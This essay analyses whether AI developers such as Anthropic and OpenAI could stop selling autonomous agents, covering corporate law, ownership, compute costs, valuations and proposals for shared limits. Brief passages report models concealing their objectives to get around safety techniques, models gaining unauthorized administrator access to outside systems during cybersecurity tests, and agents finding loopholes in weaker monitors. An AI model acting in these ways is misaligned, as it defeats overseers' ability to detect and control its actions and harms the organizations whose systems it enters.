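Design can do more to keep a tool from acting on its own if the tool is narrow. A model that only predicts protein structures can't process invoices. For general models, Aguirre suggests limiting their ability to plan, or training them to avoid questions about what to do. But customers pay for answers to those questions. A model that would not say how to fix a bug or which contract clause to change would be useless to many programmers and lawyers. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous, and Drexler sees no clear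 line between safe services and unsafe agents.

Legal liability could make customers less eager to build agents. Aguirre proposes holding the creators and providers of highly capable, general and autonomous systems responsible for harm even if they weren't careless, with lighter rules for passive systems. In the worked example, the agent saves the employer only $80 more per report than the tool does, so the employer would choose the tool if liability added more than $80 to the price of each run. But Aguirre's proposal exempts end users, so a court would have to decide whether a company that puts an answering model in a loop is a user or the creator of a new system.

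## Does the money already raised oblige a developer to build agents?

If a developer that now sells agents decided to sell only answers and predictions, shareholders might sue its directors, suppliers would still expect payment for computing, founders and staff would lose much of their wealth, and rivals would keep improving their agents. The legal duty to shareholders is the weakest of these pressures, and competition is probably the strongest.

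### What directors owe shareholders

Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies, and Delaware courts rarely overrule a product decision that directors made in good faith, with adequate information and no conflict of interest. The directors of even an ordinary company could drop a profitable product because they feared lawsuits or a ruined reputation. Their decision would be harder to defend in court if they announced that they were giving up profit purely to help people outside the company.

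The duty is much stricter when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). In 2022, Elon Musk offered far more for Twitter than its advisers thought it was worth. The directors would have breached their duty by refusing, even if they considered him the wrong owner.

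A public benefit corporation could have refused to build agents. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law does not specify how much weight each of the three should get. A decision meets this duty if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, and if a person of sound judgment could have approved it.

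The law therefore lets Anthropic's directors stop selling agents because they think agents are dangerous, but it also lets them sell more. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and in a listed company they need shares worth $2 million, or about 24,000 shares at Anthropic's IPO price. Someone who feared losing a job to Claude, or a more serious harm from it, could not bring this kind of case.

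Courts have little experience with this. Ortutay notes that the few publicly traded public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are all much smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told her that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

Shareholders who dislike a company's strategy can normally vote out its directors or sell to a buyer who will. At Anthropic, neither works without the founders' consent. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, even if Anthropic issues new stock.

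*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes two situations in which outside shareholders would have more influence. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the founders' share follows the split among the ordinary Class A shares, which the public can buy. The founders' share also disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

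The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body of up to five trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic. Existing trustees choose new ones. At the time of the IPO, one seat was empty, and the other trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve.

The trust elects a majority of the seven directors, but it has less control than that suggests. It chooses three by itself, and the founders choose another three through their control of the general shareholder vote. The trust nominates the seventh, but Ortutay reports that appointing or removing that director requires the consent of a board committee that the founders are likely to control. Gadinis points out that the trustees can't make everyday decisions and might be unable to remove a majority of the board. Mowshowitz concludes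 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

The largest outside investors have even less say. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the offering and Google 13.4%. Both hold Class N shares, which have no vote except where the law requires one. If the founders and the trust agreed to give up agents, shareholders could do little except sell. If the founders and the trust disagreed, the seventh director might decide the matter.

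### OpenAI after its restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it added a company whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. In October 2025 it turned that company into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, with no cap on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the Group's directors and can remove them. At the time of the change it owned about 26% of the Group, and Microsoft owned about 27%.

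*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes OpenAI's charter, in which OpenAI claims a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity. The charter is a statement of principles, so it binds directors less than the terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Under those terms, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. This is stricter than Anthropic's balancing rule. If OpenAI's directors concluded that autonomous agents were unsafe, they would have to ignore the lost profit.

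The OpenAI Foundation's directors might be slow to reach that conclusion. The Foundation controls OpenAI Group, but the two had almost the same directors after the restructuring, so the directors were mostly overseeing themselves. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, and it also received the right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Unlike Anthropic's trust, the Foundation would lose a great deal of money if OpenAI gave up a profitable product.

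### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic states on the cover of its prospectus that it has a duty to balance profit against other interests. Investors therefore had clear notice that it might forgo profit, though the cover doesn't specify when or how much. Mowshowitz titled one section of his commentary on the filing "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits", yet his first takeaway is that the company downplays its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

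Anthropic is more explicit about the dangers of agents. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warns that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that measuring whether they are aligned may become harder. It also doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover the worst accidents.

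Some of this has already happened on a small scale. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that four Anthropic models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One found a password, used it to become an administrator, collected more credentials and changed settings. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks.

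Companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves from shareholders who later say they weren't warned. These warnings would make it harder for shareholders to claim that Anthropic misled them, whether it restricted its agents or kept selling them and something went badly wrong.

### Is self-improvement the core plan?

A developer could stop selling agents and still build them for its own use. According to Nolan, Anthropic tells investors that Claude writes much of its code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. Anthropic warns that a misaligned model doing this work could introduce flaws into future models.

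Mowshowitz goes further and interprets the filing to mean that the core business plan is "closing the loop," or having AI do the research needed to build better AI. He adds that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

The passages that Nolan and Mills report support a weaker version of his reading. They show that AI already does much of Anthropic's research and coding, and that Anthropic thinks its success depends largely on having the best frontier models. Anthropic would therefore probably fall behind if its rivals automated research and it did not. But both passages describe risks, and neither presents self-improvement as the center of the business. "Core plan" seems a fair description of how Anthropic might stay ahead, but a less convincing one of how it makes money, because its revenue comes from customers using Claude.

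This use of agents makes the funding problem harder for a company that builds none. It would have lower revenue than its rivals and would also have to do more of its research with people, or with slower tools that people supervise.

### What else could the computing do?

Anthropic's compute contracts oblige it to pay for capacity regardless of what it runs. It could use most of the same chips to serve a chatbot, train a model for scientists or search for new materials. Mills reports that missing certain payments could put Anthropic in default on other agreements, so it could not simply stop paying the supplier it needed least.

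A developer would have trouble finding enough paying work to cover its costs. After the first year, Anthropic owes an average of about $117 billion a year through 2030, and its other costs were running at $22 billion a year. On the middle estimates for 2031, a company with an audience like ChatGPT's might earn about $60 billion from answers and scientific predictions combined. Anthropic, whose consumer business is much smaller, might earn only $20 billion.

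A company selling answers would itself need little of the capacity. Serving 2 billion users would cost $37 billion a year at Anthropic's list prices, but Anthropic spent about 15 cents serving customers for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. At that ratio, the cost would be about $6 billion. Another $13 billion would keep spending on new models at Anthropic's early 2026 rate, leaving $98 billion of capacity to resell.

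| Yearly amount | Audience like ChatGPT's | Smaller audience |
|---|---|---|
| Compute payments and other costs | $139 billion | $139 billion |
| Revenue from answers and predictions | $60 billion | $20 billion |
| Gap that resale must fill | $79 billion | $119 billion |
| Capacity left to resell, at cost | $98 billion | $102 billion |
| Resale price needed per dollar of cost | $0.81 | $1.17 |

The company with the larger audience could resell its spare capacity at a 19% loss and still break even. The smaller one would have to resell at a profit, which might have been possible in the third quarter of 2026, when computing was scarce and short-notice capacity was expensive.

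SpaceX already rents out spare computing capacity, and Sam Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI was looking at ways to sell capacity to other companies. But SpaceX owns its data centers, while Anthropic rents most of its computing. Standard cloud contracts usually forbid customers from reselling capacity, so Anthropic would probably need its suppliers' permission. Those suppliers might prefer to take the capacity back and sell it themselves, at least while demand is strong.

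Even a poor resale price might not bankrupt a developer, though it would infuriate shareholders. If the company with the larger audience recovered only 50 cents on the dollar, it would lose about $30 billion a year, or just under $100 billion over the three and a quarter years to the end of 2030. Anthropic had roughly $250 billion of cash and credit after its IPO.

Reselling computing capacity works much less well if several developers give up agents together. Demand would fall just as they all tried to sell, and the price might drop far below 50 cents. If only one developer gave up agents, it could escape its contracts more easily, but the buyers of its capacity would probably use it to run their own agents, leaving the world with nearly as many as before.

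### Money that arrives in stages

Some investors pay only when a company reaches agreed milestones, which could influence what it builds. Anthropic's known milestones mostly concern chips. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as AMD's chips reached certain stages of delivery and use, and it paid $2.5 billion of that at the IPO. Google bought about $10 billion of stock and will provide another $10 billion if certain conditions are met.

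Zinner notes that suppliers also have contractual rights over financing and unpaid rent, but says this doesn't show that anyone has used those rights to pressure Anthropic. AMD's milestones give Anthropic a reason to install more chips but don't require it to run agents on them.

Amazon's investment in OpenAI may be closer to a payment for agents. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, starting with $15 billion. The Information reported that the other $35 billion could depend on OpenAI listing its shares or reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under that definition, OpenAI could earn the $35 billion by building agents that can replace most workers.

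However, OpenAI would also receive the money if it listed its shares, which it could do with the products it already has. The condition gives it a strong reason to impress stock market investors. That may still encourage it to build agents, but it does not oblige it to build AGI.

In 2025, SoftBank led a $40 billion investment in OpenAI that would have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't completed its corporate restructuring by the end of the year. OpenAI completed it in October. This is much better evidence that investors can change a developer, because the condition was specific and OpenAI stood to lose half the money. But the condition concerned investors' rights and left OpenAI free to choose its products.

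### What founders and staff could lose

Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the IPO price. Each has pledged to give away 80%, which would leave about $4 billion. If giving up agents cut the share price by 90%, a founder would still have $400 million after keeping the pledge. The founders' personal comfort is therefore unlikely to decide whether the company builds agents.

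However, the pledges create another incentive. Together the founders have promised shares worth about $112 billion at the IPO price, and Anthropic has put another 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion, into a Public Benefit Fund. A 90% fall in the share price would reduce future donations by more than $160 billion. Someone who expected that money to save many lives could feel morally obliged to protect the share price. The trustees have no personal financial stake, but they too might care about the lost donations.

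Employees have made fewer public promises, and most will not be left with $400 million. They also have some voting power through the Class E shares that Anthropic gives to staff other than the founders. These shares carry votes only on certain limited matters and no claim on profits, so employees' financial interest comes from the ordinary stock they receive as pay. A lower share price would make it more expensive to keep them, because each dollar of stock-based pay would require more shares.

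Staff can have great power over a company without any formal control, as OpenAI's did in 2023. Its nonprofit board, which had full legal authority, fired Altman on 17 November. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and a planned sale of employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion was in doubt. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

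The case is weak evidence about agents because a later review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to a dispute about a dangerous product, and because many employees seem to have been loyal to Altman. But it suggests that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could win a board vote and still be unable to carry out the decision if enough staff refused to work under it.

### Competition and the need for more capital

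Anthropic doesn't urgently need more money from investors. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion, and the IPO and private sale then brought in about $117 billion after fees. OpenAI is in a weaker position because it is still losing money heavily, and by early November its latest funding round had not reached even its reduced target. Investors have more influence when they can still refuse to put money in, so OpenAI probably has less freedom than Anthropic to abandon a product its investors like.

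Plenty of cash doesn't protect a developer from competition. Anthropic's customers move quickly to better models, so they would soon start leaving if Anthropic fell behind. A developer that sold only answers would also lose the revenue that pays for its next model, while its rivals could spend more on theirs.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators into the company whether or not other developers do, but that other parts of its plan to pace AI development have to apply across the industry. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a 2023 promise to stop training more capable models if its safety measures weren't ready. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

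The position is reasonable if a pause by Anthropic would only send its customers to a less careful company. It is also convenient, because an industry-wide agreement may never come and Anthropic can keep growing until then. Several developers have proposed common limits, but until they agree on any, each can give the same reason for continuing.

This pressure would exist even if Anthropic had no shareholders. A nonprofit that wanted to keep the best model would need nearly as much computing power, and selling agents would be an obvious way to pay for it. Investors speed up the race by funding all the competitors at once, but slowing down alone would be risky for a developer even without them.

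### When developers gave up revenue

Developers have sometimes refused revenue, though usually in amounts they could afford. Anthropic had a version of Claude ready in 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid starting a race, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In September 2025, when its annual revenue run rate was about $5 billion, Anthropic stopped selling to companies under Chinese control. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later put the cost at several hundred million dollars. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model to selected organizations because the model was so good at finding security flaws.

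Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the most relevant case because it concerned autonomy. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the department later labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September.

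The contract was worth at most $200 million, about 1.4% of Anthropic's run rate at the time. But Anthropic's finance chief told the court that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars of revenue in 2026, because other customers might stay away. The company held to its position, and its revenue kept growing quickly anyway. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an otherwise critical post, credits the company with some good decisions that came "at substantial cost".

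A company's decision to forgo a line of business may not last. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google chose not to renew a contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon and promised not to develop AI for weapons. It removed that promise in February 2025, citing global competition in AI.

OpenAI also made a safety promise that it seems not to have kept. In 2023 it said it would spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on controlling future superintelligent AI. *Fortune* reported in 2024 that the team responsible never received that much, and OpenAI dissolved the team within a year of creating it. Computing power that safety researchers don't use can go to products, so keeping a promise like this means giving up more revenue as demand for those products grows.

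None of these companies gave up its main product. Dropping agents would probably cost Anthropic more than half of its revenue, many times what it lost by leaving the Chinese market. The refusals show that leaders can resist commercial pressure on a particular use of AI, but they are weak evidence that they would give up most of the business.

### Could investors slow the pursuit of AGI?

Investors who want profit soon might discourage the riskiest research. After Anthropic announced its plans to list, Forrester predicted that the company would make Claude Code cheaper to run before making it much more capable. A shareholder who cared mainly about next year's earnings would probably approve. Anthropic spent about 40% of its revenue on developing new models in the first half of 2026. If it spent the same share in the third quarter, halving that spending would have turned its $567 million operating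 loss into a profit of nearly $3 billion.

Such an investor would still like agents, because an agent that processes invoices with today's model brings in revenue immediately, while research toward AGI costs billions and may benefit a competitor. Pressure for profit could therefore lead developers to build many more office agents and make slower progress toward systems that outperform people at almost everything.

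Some evidence supports this view. Anthropic advertised Claude Opus 5.5 partly on its lower cost per task, and it has cut its prices. But its purchase commitments grew almost sixfold in the first nine months of 2026, and investors bought its shares anyway. At the price they paid, they need years of rapid growth to earn their return, so they have little reason to demand cuts in the research that might produce that growth.

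Investors could lose patience if growth stopped. Anthropic's outside shareholders can't vote for less research, but they could sell their shares, which could lower the share price and make new capital more expensive. A company with $117 billion a year of computing to pay for would then have to choose between training its next model and serving more customers with the current one. Serving customers would bring in money sooner, and those customers are probably buying mostly agents.

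## What would investors pay for a developer without agents?

A company that sold only answers and scientific predictions to an audience like ChatGPT's might be worth about $230 billion today, or 15% of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion IPO valuation. An existing developer that dropped agents while its rivals kept them would probably be worth less. If every developer dropped agents, each could keep much more of its value, because customers would have no agents to switch to.

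### What funders have paid so far

Investors can't buy shares in LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, which is building Scientist AI. It started with $35 million to $40 million from philanthropists. In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million, or about US$215 million, according to LawZero (2026). Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reports that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing capacity in Canada. LawZero says it is a nonprofit so that market and government pressures can't compromise its work, though governments may now supply most of its budget. Anthropic raised $141 billion before its IPO, more than 500 times LawZero's total funding if all the promised money arrives.

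Investors have put much more into laboratories that have no agent to sell yet. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, is valued at $32 billion with no product or revenue. That valuation dates from April 2025, and Nvidia has since bought a stake of undisclosed size. *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) puts SSI's total funding at $7 billion.

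SSI's valuation shows that some investors will wait years for revenue, but not that they would accept a company that never sells agents. SSI's only planned product is "a safe superintelligence", according to the announcement of its Nvidia deal (NVIDIA, 2026), which includes no promise to limit the product to answering questions. An investor who saw a 2% chance of SSI becoming as valuable as Anthropic could justify nearly all of its $32 billion valuation, ignoring dilution and the wait.

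Investors in AMI Labs, founded by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, are probably paying for agents too, though of a different kind. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Cathay Capital's *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026). It sounds closer to Bengio's proposal because it also builds world models, but its models predict the consequences of actions so that they can plan what to do. *Yann LeCun’s AMI Raises $1BN Seed Round* (Patience, 2026) lists its target markets as industry, robotics and healthcare, and factories buy robots to move things.

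Isomorphic Labs is the best example of a company built on predictions. It raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, bringing its outside capital to about $2.6 billion (Buntz, 2026, *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’*). Jensen has since reported a $5 billion fundraise. If Isomorphic sold 10% to 25% of itself in that round, as companies often do in large rounds, it would be worth roughly $20 billion to $50 billion. However, Isomorphic Labs (2026) planned to spend part of the May money on its own drug candidates, so investors are also buying a share of future drug sales.

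### Bengio on cost and adoption

In an April 2026 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that training Scientist AI shouldn't cost much more than training an ordinary frontier model. It would use the same kinds of neural network and much of the same data, but with a different training objective and a data format that separates what people say from what is true. Bengio thinks the system might even be more capable, because it would have to support its conclusions with step-by-step arguments, as in a mathematical proof.

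LawZero plans to test this cheaply in two ways. It will train small models from scratch, with fewer than 10 billion adjustable numbers, or weights, and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It will also continue training a larger existing model with the new objective. The second approach should produce a more useful system, but Bengio's mathematical safety guarantees apply only to models trained from scratch. He thinks a convincing demonstration would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and a full-scale model would cost billions.

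The cost of a guardrail depends on how capable it has to be. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that training a guardrail as capable as the agent it watches would double the computing needed. Bengio said this was roughly right, but added that a guardrail specialized in predicting harm needs less computing than a full model. Anthropic spent about 40 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing for new models in the first half of 2026, so doubling that spending would have caused heavy losses. Several developers could share the cost of one guardrail, though, which is an argument for an outside supplier.

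Wiblin found it odd that no leading developer had invested in Scientist AI if it could be both safer and more capable. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, so the companies didn't really understand the idea. He added that they were too busy competing to consider much beyond small improvements to their current methods. Wiblin suggested that a company far behind the leaders might take the risk, since it had less to lose. Bengio found this plausible, but neither named a candidate.

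According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, critics object that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter because frontier AI advances so fast and costs so much to match. The funding figures support this objection, since at its early 2026 rate Anthropic would spend the equivalent of LawZero's entire funding on computing for new models in about a week.

Staying a year behind the frontier would be much cheaper. Last year's level of ability might be enough for a company that explains chemistry to students, but it might not be enough for a guardrail. Bengio warned that an agent could find loopholes in a monitor less capable than itself. Training a strong existing model further would narrow the gap, but the developer would lose the guarantees.

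Bengio conceded in the interview that people are demanding and building agents, and said that LawZero's next step after the guardrail is an agentic version of Scientist AI. It would choose actions by using the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve the user's goal without causing harm. An investor in a company built on Scientist AI might therefore be paying for its future sales of safer agents.

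Bengio would prefer a coalition of governments to provide the billions that a full-scale model needs, because safety benefits countries that don't pay for it. Governments already spend on this scale for CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which costs its member states more than $1 billion a year. But governments can fund a laboratory without expecting a profit, so their support is weak evidence of what investors would pay.

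### What the revenue would be worth

The calculation that turns a share price into required revenue also works in reverse:

Price today = future revenue × profit margin × price-earnings ratio ÷ (1 + return)^years

With a 25% profit margin, a price-to-earnings ratio of 25 and a 10% annual return over five years, each dollar of revenue in 2031 is worth $3.88 today. The table applies this value to the estimates for a company with an audience like ChatGPT's.

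| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from answers, around 2031 | $7 billion | $54 billion | $224 billion |
| Revenue from scientific predictions | $0.8 billion | $5.6 billion | $23 billion |
| Total revenue | $8 billion | $60 billion | $247 billion |
| Value today | $31 billion | $230 billion | $960 billion |
| Value as a share of $1.5 trillion | 2% | 15% | 64% |
| Revenue as a share of Anthropic's yearly compute payments ($117 billion) | 7% | 51% | 211% |

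Drug royalties would add little because they arrive so late. In the high estimate, they reach $20 billion a year in 2038. If investors pay only 10 times the after-tax profit because patents expire, that income is worth about $50 billion today. The middle estimate of $2 billion a year is worth about $5 billion.

A 25% after-tax margin looks achievable for the middle case. Serving the company's users might cost $6 billion a year and developing new models $13 billion. If its other costs matched Anthropic's present $22 billion, it would have $19 billion left before tax and $15 billion after, which is 25% of revenue. The $13 billion is the weakest assumption, because rivals selling agents could spend several times as much on their next models by 2031.

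These values suit a new company better than an existing one. A company worth $230 billion could sell a 5% stake for $11.5 billion, nearly enough to pay for a year of model development at Anthropic's early 2026 rate. It couldn't take over Anthropic's compute contracts, because they cost almost twice this company's revenue. Only a company in the high case could pay for those contracts, and it would need to succeed with subscribers, advertisers, professionals and laboratories at once.

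### If one developer drops agents

Suppose Anthropic breaks even until the autumn of 2027 and then drops agents, while its rivals keep theirs. Most of its business customers leave. Its consumer audience is small, so it earns about $20 billion a year from answers and predictions. It still has the roughly $250 billion it held after the IPO, but it also has about $102 billion of computing capacity a year that it no longer needs. Its value then depends largely on the price it can get for that capacity.

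| | Resale at 80 cents per dollar of cost | Resale at 50 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the remaining business | $78 billion | $78 billion |
| Cash | $250 billion | $250 billion |
| Losses to the end of 2030 | −$122 billion | −$221 billion |
| Total | $206 billion | $107 billion |

Shareholders would lose 86% to 93% of the IPO valuation, and most of what remained would be cash they had recently put in. These figures understate the loss because they leave out $449 billion of commitments due after 2030, only part of which a much smaller company could use. They also assume a business with $20 billion of revenue earns a 25% margin, which would require dismissing most of the staff.

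OpenAI would keep more of its value because its audience is larger. The middle estimate, before counting OpenAI's own compute contracts, is $230 billion, or 18% of the $1.25 trillion valuation the company was seeking in November.

Investors who own shares in every developer would lose much less, because Anthropic's former customers would spend their money with other developers. Google, which owned 13.4% of Anthropic after the IPO, might even gain. Its stake, worth about $200 billion at the IPO price, would lose about $180 billion in value. But Google also sells agents, and on the same valuation assumptions it could make up the loss by winning about an eighth of the revenue investors had expected Anthropic to earn from agents.

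This is bad news for a developer that hopes to set an example, because its own shareholders would bear nearly all of the cost.

### If every developer accepts the same limit

Now suppose that every developer had to get a person's approval for each action its systems took. Customers who wanted to save labor could buy only supervised tools. How much revenue developers kept would depend on how much less useful those tools were than autonomous agents.

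In the earlier example of the analyst's report, the tool provides 77% of the agent's labor savings. If only one in fifty of the agent's reports failed and checking each one took 15 minutes, that share would fall to 57%. The table assumes that sellers keep the same fraction of the savings as before, and that Anthropic would have earned the $387 billion needed to justify its IPO price.

| Case | Revenue in 2031 | Net margin | Price-earnings ratio | Anthropic's value today |
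|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $387 billion | 25% | 25 | $1.5 trillion |
| Tools earn 77% as much | $298 billion | 25% | 25 | $1.16 trillion |
| Tools earn 57% as much | $221 billion | 25% | 25 | $860 billion |
| Tools earn 57%, and developers spend less on new models | $221 billion | 33% | 15 | $680 billion |
| Tools earn 57%, and cheaper rivals catch up | $221 billion | 15% | 15 | $310 billion |
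| Tools earn 20% as much | $77 billion | 25% | 25 | $300 billion |

The last row is based on present spending. Non-agent products probably bring in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. Agents use far more tokens than tools that keep stopping for approval, so a customer who pays by the token would spend much less on such a tool, even if it saved nearly as much labor. But a fifth is probably too low for a developer without agents, because some customers who now pay for agents would pay for supervised tools if agents weren't available. Developers could also charge more per token or sell subscriptions.

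A limit on how far models can improve could raise or lower profit margins. If no developer could improve its models, each could safely spend less on development. Cutting that cost from 40 cents to 10 cents per dollar of revenue would leave a margin of about 33%, with other costs at 2026 levels. But the leading developer would lose its lead, because makers of cheap open-weight models would reach the same limit a year or two later, and customers would then have little reason to pay more for Claude. A limit on autonomy alone might preserve some of that lead, because developers could still compete to give better answers.

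Even in the worst cases in the table, Anthropic is worth about $300 billion, before counting cash or losses on unused capacity. That is nearly four times what it would be worth if it were the only developer to drop agents. A chief executive who refuses to drop agents unilaterally could therefore reasonably support a rule that applies to every developer.

But the rule would have to cover nearly everyone. If it applied only to American companies, their customers could run agents built elsewhere, and the American industry would be in the same position as the company that stopped alone. Anyone who has already downloaded an open-weight model could also keep running it in a loop. The limit would work best for large companies, because they have auditors and insurers, and reputations to protect. They are also the customers who spend the most.

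Lenders might be harder to protect than shareholders. Anthropic could pay for its computing with revenue of $221 billion but not with $77 billion, and other developers would be trying to sell spare capacity at the same time. Reuters reports in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing of this kind makes trouble at one company more likely to spread. Google and Amazon, for instance, sell computing to Anthropic and own its shares, so they would lose on both if it failed.

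Phasing in the limit would reduce the financial shock. About half of Anthropic's commitments fall due by the end of 2030, and developers could sign smaller contracts after that. But a 2031 deadline would be of little use to anyone who thinks autonomous agents could cause a catastrophe within a few years.

### What share prices have shown so far

The clearest market reaction to agents came in early 2026, when Anthropic released plug-ins that let Cowork, its office agent, do legal, sales and financial work. Reuters reported on 4 February that software and services companies in the S&P 500 had lost about $830 billion in market value since 28 January. Anthropic's valuation that month was $380 billion.

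Agents can't explain all of that fall. Microsoft alone lost more than $350 billion in market value on 29 January, after investors worried about its cloud growth and AI spending. The fall also didn't depend entirely on autonomy. Thomson Reuters, one of the companies hit hardest, sells legal answers, and a better answering tool would threaten it even without agents.

Still, the sell-off suggests that investors expect agents to draw revenue from software budgets as well as wages. If they expected all of it to come from wages, they would have had less reason to sell shares in software companies. However, customers that replace workers with agents also need fewer software licenses, so the sell-off doesn't rule out revenue from wages.

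Calls to slow AI development have had no such visible effect. By September, leaders of several developers had publicly supported slowing down, yet in November investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed shared limits, and the next day Anthropic's shares were still well above their late-November price. Share prices alone can't show why. Purchases by index funds may have hidden a negative reaction. Investors may also have thought that no limit would take effect, or that a limit would help the companies already ahead.

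Investors react quickly when they expect developers to need less computing. On 27 January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that it could build a strong model cheaply, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value. Its value recovered within months as developers kept buying chips. A binding limit on AI could cause a similar fall, which might last if developers then bought fewer chips.

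### Proposals for a common limit

OpenAI's proposal would cost developers less than a ban on autonomous agents, because it would limit AI's capability rather than its autonomy. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), The Next Web reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. An agent that processes invoices about as well as a person would be well within such limits, so developers could still earn most of the revenue from replacing office workers.

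OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A lower score means better prediction, so the limit would be a minimum perplexity.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He added that the limit would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. Developers use this training to make agents better at completing tasks, and Bengio blames it for giving AI systems goals that nobody chose. A perplexity limit might therefore hold back a system built purely to predict while leaving developers free to make their agents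 more effective.

Developers also risk breaking antitrust law if they agree on limits among themselves. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that developers could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

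Public statements alone may be weak proof of an agreement, but a signed pact to withhold agents would be much easier to challenge in court. Customers would have fewer products to choose from, and developers could save a great deal on new models, both effects a plaintiff would expect from a cartel. Good intentions might not protect the developers. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The Court held that competitors can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

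A limit imposed by Congress would avoid most of this risk, and US law generally allows competitors to lobby for one together. It would also reassure a developer's shareholders that a rival couldn't quietly break the agreement and take the company's customers.
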